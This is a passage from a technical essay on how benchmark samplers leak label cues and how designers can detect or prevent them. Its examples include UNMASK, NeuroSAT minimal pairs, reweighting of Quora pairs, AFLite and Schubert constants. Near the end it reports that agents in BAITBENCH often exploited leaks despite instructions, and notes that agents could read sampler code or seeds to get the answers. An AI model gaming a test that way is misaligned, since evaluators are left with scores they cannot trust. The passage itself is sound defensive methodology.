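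### Step 6: Have a language model write rules

Asking a language model for short programs that predict the label can uncover cues nobody thought to test. The programs should run on cases the language model hasn't seen, and someone needs to read any that score well, because a program with a perfect score may use either the true rule or one created by the sampling. Chau and colleagues found the fault in their Schubert data this way.

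*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a similar search in text datasets. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a one-line true-or-false test, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". Another language model checks that each test matches its description. The system then merges near-duplicates, keeps the tests that are significantly associated with a label, and checks them again on separate data.

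On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, this produced ten cues. Several were already known, such as negation, which suggested a contradiction, and many shared words, which suggested that the second sentence follows from the first.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing models that judge responses. They found cues such as length and formatting in several parts, but none of 95 candidates was significant in the part on following precise instructions. They acknowledge that this part could have no surface cue, or one that their tests can't express. Their method also can't find cues such as topic or writing style, so it would probably miss much of what separates the fake-news classes.

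### Step 7: Inspect the model or edit its inputs

Finding out whether a particular model uses a cue requires examining the model itself. Its weights or internal values can suggest what it responds to, but a more direct test is to change the cue in the input and see whether the prediction changes. The change should leave the correct answer and the rest of the input as intact as possible.

UNMASK does this with a language model that rewrites sentence pairs to remove a cue while keeping the label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the cue if its probability for the label associated with that cue falls by enough on average, and by more than chance would explain. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten MultiNLI cues, and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, used six. The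 counts were the same in three training runs.

One of the strongest cues in the data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with this pattern as without it, but neither classifier passed the test for it. Learning such a pattern may do little to improve a model's predictions if the pattern is rare or if other cues already cover the same examples.

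Training methods that reduce reliance on the cues also helped. The best one raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on shared words and similar shortcuts. This supports the claim that BERT had been using at least some of the cues.

The edits are imperfect controls. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of a sentence, and when several cues occur together, the system removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what a single cue contributes.

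Removing a word can also fail to change a model's predictions because the edited text still contains similar words. On two collections of film reviews, the search found words strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, but removing them barely changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment that the task is about. But an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive will often have to substitute a similar word, so BERT could rely entirely on words of praise and still make the same prediction.

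## How benchmark designers can prevent it

Designers can rule out many cues while they are still choosing the sampler, including some that nobody has thought of. Finding a leak after the dataset is published does not correct the scores already reported on it. Five designs rule out cues in advance, listed roughly in order of strength: random assignment, selection by label alone, matched negatives, minimal pairs and a held-out sampler.

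### Assigning the class at random

Sometimes the designer decides which class a case belongs to. Someone who trains a language model can choose which texts go into its training data, and someone who records brain activity can choose when to show each picture. If they choose by coin flip, no feature a case had before the flip, including those the designer never considered, can predict its label except by luck.

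In a large dataset, random assignment usually leaves only small differences between classes. Suppose 10% of all texts carry a marker and the designer randomly puts 1,000 texts in each class. The share with the marker will typically differ between the classes by about √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, so a rule based on the marker would be right about 50.7% of the time. In practice, when researchers randomly choose which texts a language model is trained on and which are left out, blind classifiers score at chance.

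Assigning labels by coin flip prevents only the leaks that arise before the flip. If the designer later filters one class or saves its files in another format, a model can use that difference to predict the label. The main limitation is that designers can't set most labels, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether a structure constant is zero.

### Selecting by label alone

If the designer can't choose the labels, the next best design is to draw cases at random within each class from a single natural population. The selection term is then the same for every input, so the sampler adds no cue. This doesn't work if the positives come from one archive and the negatives from another, because the two classes then come from different populations.

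The designer should also report results at the natural class frequencies. If a share π of the population is positive, and a model catches a share s of the positives and wrongly flags a share f of the negatives, its precision in the population is πs/(πs + (1 − π)f). With π = 1%, s = 90% and f = 0.91%, the precision is 50%.

A balanced test set may have too few negatives to measure this. Among 1,000 negatives, the model would wrongly flag only about nine, and the 95% interval for f would run from about 0.3% to 1.5%. The precision could then range from 38% to 74%. With 100,000 negatives, that range narrows to 48% to 52%. It therefore makes sense to balance only the training data, if any, and to keep many more negatives for testing. Adding negatives is easy when a program computes the features and hard when people have to measure them, as with King and Zeng's pairs of countries.

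The disadvantage of drawing negatives at random is that they are as easy to classify as negatives in the natural population. For example, comparing lengths would identify more than nine in ten randomly drawn Schubert zeros.

### Matching the negatives

Matching makes the negatives harder to tell from the positives. For networks, *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* gives a simple matching algorithm. The designer makes a list in which each node appears once for every edge it has, then draws two entries at random. The designer draws again if the entries are the same node, are connected, or already form one of the negatives. Otherwise, the pair becomes a negative. Nodes therefore appear among the negatives in proportion to their degree, as they do among the edges.

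With matched negatives, the degree rule's average AUC fell only to 0.54 rather than to 0.5, perhaps because the algorithm rejects pairs that are already connected. Two popular nodes are more likely to be connected, so the algorithm rejects such pairs more often, and the nodes in the remaining negatives have slightly lower degrees than the nodes in the edges.

Matching also changed how 26 methods ranked. A standard graph neural network rose from 14th to 2nd place, and node2vec, which learns from random walks through the network, rose from 17th to 5th. Aiyappa and colleagues compared the rankings with and without matching to results from a recommendation task, in which each method picks the 50 most likely partners for every node. The ranking based on matched negatives agreed better with the recommendation results. This supports matching, because the recommendation task uses no sampled negatives.

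Matching negatives to positives removes cues only in the features the designer lists, and it can create cues in others. In DUD-E, for example, the decoys matched the active molecules on weight and charge, but a model could still identify them by their structure. Designers who match negatives should therefore rerun a blind baseline afterwards, using features that were not part of the matching.

### Building minimal pairs

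A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one small detail and have opposite labels. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) used such pairs to train NeuroSAT, a neural network that predicts whether a logical formula is satisfiable. They point out that it is easy to construct sets of formulas in which crude statistics predict the answer perfectly, and that a network trained on such a set would probably fail on other sets.

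The formulas consist of clauses, such as "x or not y", and a solution has to make every clause true. A literal is a variable or its negation, so this clause has two literals. The generator makes each pair in four steps:

1. It draws a random clause by choosing a few different variables, a little over four on average, and negating each with a probability of one half.
2. It adds the clause to the formula and uses a conventional solver to check whether the formula still has a solution.
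3. It repeats these two steps until a new clause leaves the formula without a solution. This formula is the negative.
4. It copies the formula and reverses one literal in the last clause, so that "x" becomes "not x" or the other way round. The copy is the positive.

The copy always has a solution. The formula had at least one solution before the last clause was added. Since that clause ruled out every one of them, each of its literals must be false in all of those solutions. Reversing any one of these literals makes it true in those solutions, which makes the last clause true as well.

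For example, the clauses "x or y" and "x or not y" force x to be true, and "not x or z" then forces z to be true. Adding "not x or not z" leaves no solution. If the generator negates the first literal of this clause, the clause becomes "x or not z", and the formula has a solution in which x and z are both true.

The two formulas have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in the same places, so none of these can predict the label. The signs may still predict it weakly. A solution tends to give each variable the value that matches its more common sign, and the last clause contradicts every solution to the earlier clauses. Reversing one of the last clause's literals therefore tends to make that variable's signs more one-sided. I roughly calculate that, with 40 variables, a rule that adds up how one-sided the variables are would have an AUC of at most about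 0.53.

Selsam and colleagues' results suggest that no easy cue remained. They couldn't train an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, to score above 50% even on its own training formulas. NeuroSAT, which passes messages between literals and the clauses that contain them, scored 85% on formulas with 40 variables. It correctly classified about 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could read a solution from the network's internal values for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, so when it correctly answered "satisfiable", it had nearly always found a solution. It could also solve larger formulas than it had trained on, and formulas encoding other problems, such as graph colouring.

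When the same network was trained on formulas from another sampler, where every unsatisfiable formula contained a small contradiction, it learned to detect the contradictions instead of searching for solutions. A contradiction does prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but outside that dataset, formulas without a small one can still be unsatisfiable.

The generator has to run the solver after adding each clause, and the 40-variable formulas have almost 200 clauses on average, so it is limited to formulas that a solver can handle quickly. The formulas are also unusual, because removing the last clause of any negative makes it satisfiable. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model would do on formulas from industry.

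Both formulas in a pair also have to go into the same part of the data. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can find the most similar training formula and give the opposite answer.

In other tasks, the edit itself can reveal the label, as the single swap did in the Schubert data. For example, Sanyal and colleagues built one test set by making several versions of each logic puzzle, adding a condition to a rule and sometimes a fact about that condition. Whenever the added fact negated the condition, the answer was "unknown". A model trained on these versions could learn to look for the added negation, but Sanyal and colleagues used them only for testing.

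### Holding out a sampler

A designer who has two or more samplers can keep one for testing. Cues that exist only in the training data then don't raise the test score. With three samplers, the designer can train on data from two and test on data from the third, then repeat this with each of the others as the test sampler. It helps if the samplers have different weaknesses, because a cue that all of them share will still go unnoticed.

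This is the weakest of the five designs because models can still learn the cue from the training data. The test only stops them from benefiting from it. Their scores may also fall because the new cases are unfamiliar, as in the experiments with puzzles and robot programs. Reporting a separate score for each source of test cases makes such a drop easier to interpret. Zeng and colleagues report small models' scores separately for randomly drawn examples and for counterexamples from earlier rounds.

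### Reweighting existing data

Users of an existing dataset can give its examples different weights. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the leak in Quora's question pairs, derive these weights from a simple model of how the bias arose. In their model, the designer draws a random pair of questions from a neutral population, where the cue does not predict the label. Without looking at the pair's label, the designer decides whether to add a positive or a negative, with probabilities that depend only on the cue. The designer keeps the pair if its label matches that decision and discards it otherwise.

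For a given value of the cue, let q be the probability that the designer wants a positive. Positives with this value then enter the dataset with probability q, and negatives with probability 1 − q. Weighting each positive by 1/q and each negative by 1/(1 − q) restores the original proportions.

Nobody recorded q, but designers can estimate it from the dataset. If the two classes are equally common in the neutral population, q is the share of positives among the dataset's examples with that cue value. With a share of 80%, each positive gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each negative gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Among 100 such examples, the 80 positives then have the same total weight as the 20 negatives (100), so the cue no longer predicts the label.

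The method depends on three assumptions:

- The cue is unrelated to the label in the neutral population. In the selection formula, this attributes all of the cue's predictive value to the selection term. If part of the cue is real, as with a shared border and war, the weights remove that part too.
- The designer's choice depends on nothing except the cue. If it also depended on the wording of the questions, the wording can still predict the label after reweighting.
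- Both labels occur with every value of the cue. In the original Schubert data, every triple with an even sum of lengths had a nonzero constant, so there were no zeros to which one could give more weight.

Reweighting also makes the results less precise. If a share p of the examples with some cue value are positive, n of these examples, once reweighted, give only about as much precision as 4p(1 − p)n equally weighted ones. With p = 80%, 100 examples are equivalent to 64. With p = 99%, they are equivalent to about four, because the one negative has as much weight as all 99 positives combined.

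For the Quora data, Zhang and colleagues used random forests to estimate the share of duplicates from the three counts. The resulting weights averaged 1 but ranged from 0.51 to 4,953, so a single pair had more than 1% of the total weight of about 400,000 pairs. When a share is close to zero, a small error in estimating it changes the weight greatly. They say this is why the three counts still predicted 54.4% of the labels correctly in the weighted test, compared with 51.6% for always guessing the more common label.

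They trained the same text network with and without the weights and tested both versions in several ways. The table gives accuracy in percent. MSRP and SICK are collections of sentence pairs whose designers chose the pairs differently, so they test the network on sampling methods it wasn't trained on.

| Test | Trained without weights | Trained with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quora, ordinary test | 83.97 | 82.90 |
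| Quora, weighted test | 78.76 | 80.11 |
| Questions paired with themselves | 89.46 | 92.62 |
| MSRP | 51.94 | 56.77 |
| SICK (similarity) | 64.95 | 66.05 |

The version trained with weights did worse on the ordinary test and better on all the others, so anyone choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the wrong model. The improvement on MSRP is less impressive than it looks, because both versions scored well below the roughly two thirds accuracy that comes from always guessing the more common label.

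### Adversarial filtering

Reweighting requires a known cue, but AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), can remove examples that are too easy without anyone specifying what makes them easy. *WinoGrande* is a collection of puzzles about which of two things a sentence refers to. Its designers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of about 53,000 puzzles and then discarded those 6,000. They used the trained network to turn each remaining puzzle into a list of numbers, then ran AFLite on these lists to select which puzzles to remove.

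*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a simple version of the algorithm. It trains a logistic regression on a random subset of the examples, predicts the labels of the rest, and repeats this 20 times with different subsets. Each example's score is the share of predictions for it that were right. The algorithm then removes every example with a score above 0.8, on the grounds that a linear model should not be able to solve it so reliably.

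*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that AFLite's main advantage is that it can remove biases nobody knew about. But the algorithm can't distinguish a cue created by the sampler from a true one, so it may also remove examples that are easy for a good reason, such as ordinary cases that a competent model should get right.

Filtering also selects examples by label and feature, so it can create a new cue. Suppose a balanced dataset has 2,000 examples. Of the 1,000 with some feature, 80% are positive, and of the 1,000 without it, 80% are negative. A linear model that uses only this feature gets the same 1,600 examples right every time. Removing all of them leaves 200 negatives with the feature and 200 positives without it, so the feature now predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse.

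The original algorithm avoids this by removing a limited number of examples at a time and retraining the linear models. In this example, it could stop with 800 examples left, 200 of each kind. Reweighting the full dataset would be more efficient, because the reweighted dataset would be worth about 1,280 equally weighted examples.

The main objection to the filter is that it ties the dataset to the model it uses. The remaining examples are hard for linear models trained on RoBERTa's embeddings, so RoBERTa and similar models are at a disadvantage. A different model may do better only because it makes different mistakes, and a newer one may find cues that RoBERTa missed. The filter also tends to keep wrongly labelled examples, since models' predictions often don't match the wrong labels. If 2% of 50,000 examples are wrongly labelled and the filter keeps 10,000 examples, including all the wrongly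 labelled ones, their share rises to 10%.

### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that removing cues one at a time can't succeed in general. Suppose a designer balances film reviews so that "not" and "good" each appear equally often in positive and negative ones. The phrase "not good" can still predict a negative review, so the designer has to balance pairs of words, then longer phrases. If the designer continued until every complete review appeared equally often with both labels, a model couldn't learn anything about sentiment from the dataset.

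They also object that balancing can remove useful knowledge, such as the fact that "amazing" usually means a positive review. They suggest giving models more context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on large training datasets.

Designers don't have to balance everything. If they match link-prediction negatives on degree, the model can still use the rest of the network's structure. Random assignment and minimal pairs also remove many cues at once, without a list of them. The objection about knowledge is stronger for training data than for test data. A company can train a review classifier on natural reviews and still use balanced ones to test whether it handles "not" correctly.

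Using fewer training examples makes a sampler's habits harder to learn, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Language models arrived at the odd-or-even rule from prompts that contained only a few examples from the Schubert training data.

### A better sampler for Schubert zeros

Chau and colleagues describe a dilemma for benchmark designers. Most randomly chosen cases can be uninteresting because they are easy to predict, but if the designer selects harder ones, a model may just learn how the designer selected them. For the Schubert data, designers can avoid much of this problem by using a filter that ignores the label.

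The sampler would first keep only triples in which the length of γ is the sum of the lengths of α and β. It would then apply the descent condition, which requires every descent of γ to be a descent of α or β. Every triple with a nonzero constant passes both tests. The table gives the results for all 216 triples of three-element permutations.

| Triples that remain | Zero constant | Nonzero constant |
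|---|---|---|
| All | 195 | 21 |
| Lengths match | 14 | 21 |
| Lengths match and descent condition holds | 0 | 21 |

At this size, the two conditions solve the whole task, so a benchmark would test nothing else. With four elements, some zeros pass both conditions. If α is 1324 and β is 2143, γ could be any of the six four-element permutations of length 3. Four of them appear in the product, but 1432 and 3214 don't. Both pass the descent condition, because 1324 has a descent at the second position and 2143 has descents at the first and third.

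A third known condition exposes them. If the constant is nonzero, one can reach γ from both α and β by swaps that each increase the length. Each such swap moves a larger number forward past a smaller one. No series of these swaps turns 2143 into 3214, because the 4 would have to move back to the end. Nor can they turn 2143 into 1432, because a 1 would have to replace the 2 at the start.

After filtering, the designer could keep every remaining triple or sample them at random without looking at the label. Every triple would then have the same chance of selection, whether or not its constant was zero, so sampling would add no cue within the filtered population. The results would apply only to that population. If the designer wants equal classes, sampling at random within each class still adds no cue.

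Designers could also draw equal numbers of zeros and nonzero constants for each pair of α and β, so that α and β alone can't predict the label. They would have to leave out any pair with no remaining zeros, because that pair would always have a nonzero constant.

Zeng and colleagues trained transformers on filtered triples of this kind. They put all triples from the same product into the same part of the data, so no product appeared in both training and test data. On triples that had passed only the length condition, a transformer had a Matthews correlation of 0.980, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing. Another transformer, trained and tested on triples that had passed several known conditions, still reached 0.961. It may have learned something beyond those conditions, or found another simple condition that the filter doesn't include.

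A separate experiment suggests that zeros can still be easy to identify after such a filter. For seven-element permutations, ordinary sampling produced six hard zeros in 2,048 calculations, while sampling only triples that satisfied two known inequalities produced 432. Zeng and colleagues gave the results of each method to a separate language-model agent, along with a simple decision tree and thousands of labelled examples from smaller permutations. Within an hour, the agents wrote rules that identified 188 and 189 of 190 new zeros that satisfied the inequalities. Neither rule misclassified any of 578 nonzero constants as zero.

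The designer could add these rules to the filter, but would have no reason to think the list was then complete. *Non-vanishing of Single, Double, and Triple Schubert Structure Constants* (2026) calls finding a positive rule for the constants a central open problem. Until someone finds one, a high score on filtered data could reflect a simple condition that nobody has noticed. To check, the designer would have to look inside the model or ask it for a program.

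### What to publish

Designers should publish the sampler's code and settings. For example, readers need the probability in the repaired Schubert sampler's geometric distribution to calculate how well the odd-or-even rule still works. Designers who choose among natural cases should also publish the selection rate for each kind of case and each label, so that others can correct for the selection. Zhang and colleagues similarly ask dataset providers to describe how they selected their examples and suggest that they publish official weights. Designers should also publish blind-baseline scores, which show how much of a model's score could come from features that should not matter.

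Publishing the code is risky because an AI agent could read it and look for the cue. In *BAITBENCH*, agents often used leaks even when instructed not to. If the code also includes the random seed used to produce the test set, an agent could run the code and get every answer.

Keeping the sampler secret gives little protection. In the Schubert tests, language models produced the odd-or-even rule without seeing the code. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to find the fault. A reasonable compromise is to publish the code but keep the test seed private and block agents from reading the code during the test. The designer can also run the same agent with and without the code. If the score is much higher with the code, the agent may have found a cue in the sampler, although the code can also help by explaining the task.

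Existing checklists cover some of this information. REFORMS, a checklist by Kapoor and colleagues (2024) for science that uses machine learning, includes items on where the data came from, which cases were excluded, why the sample represents the population of interest, and why each feature is legitimate to use. BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues (2024), assesses AI benchmarks against 46 practices, which include publishing the evaluation code and reporting how well random guessing does. Neither seems to require separate selection rates for positives and negatives, or a baseline that uses only suspect features.

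The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to recommending a blind baseline. One of its criteria is that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, and it recommends reporting the scores of trivial agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests.
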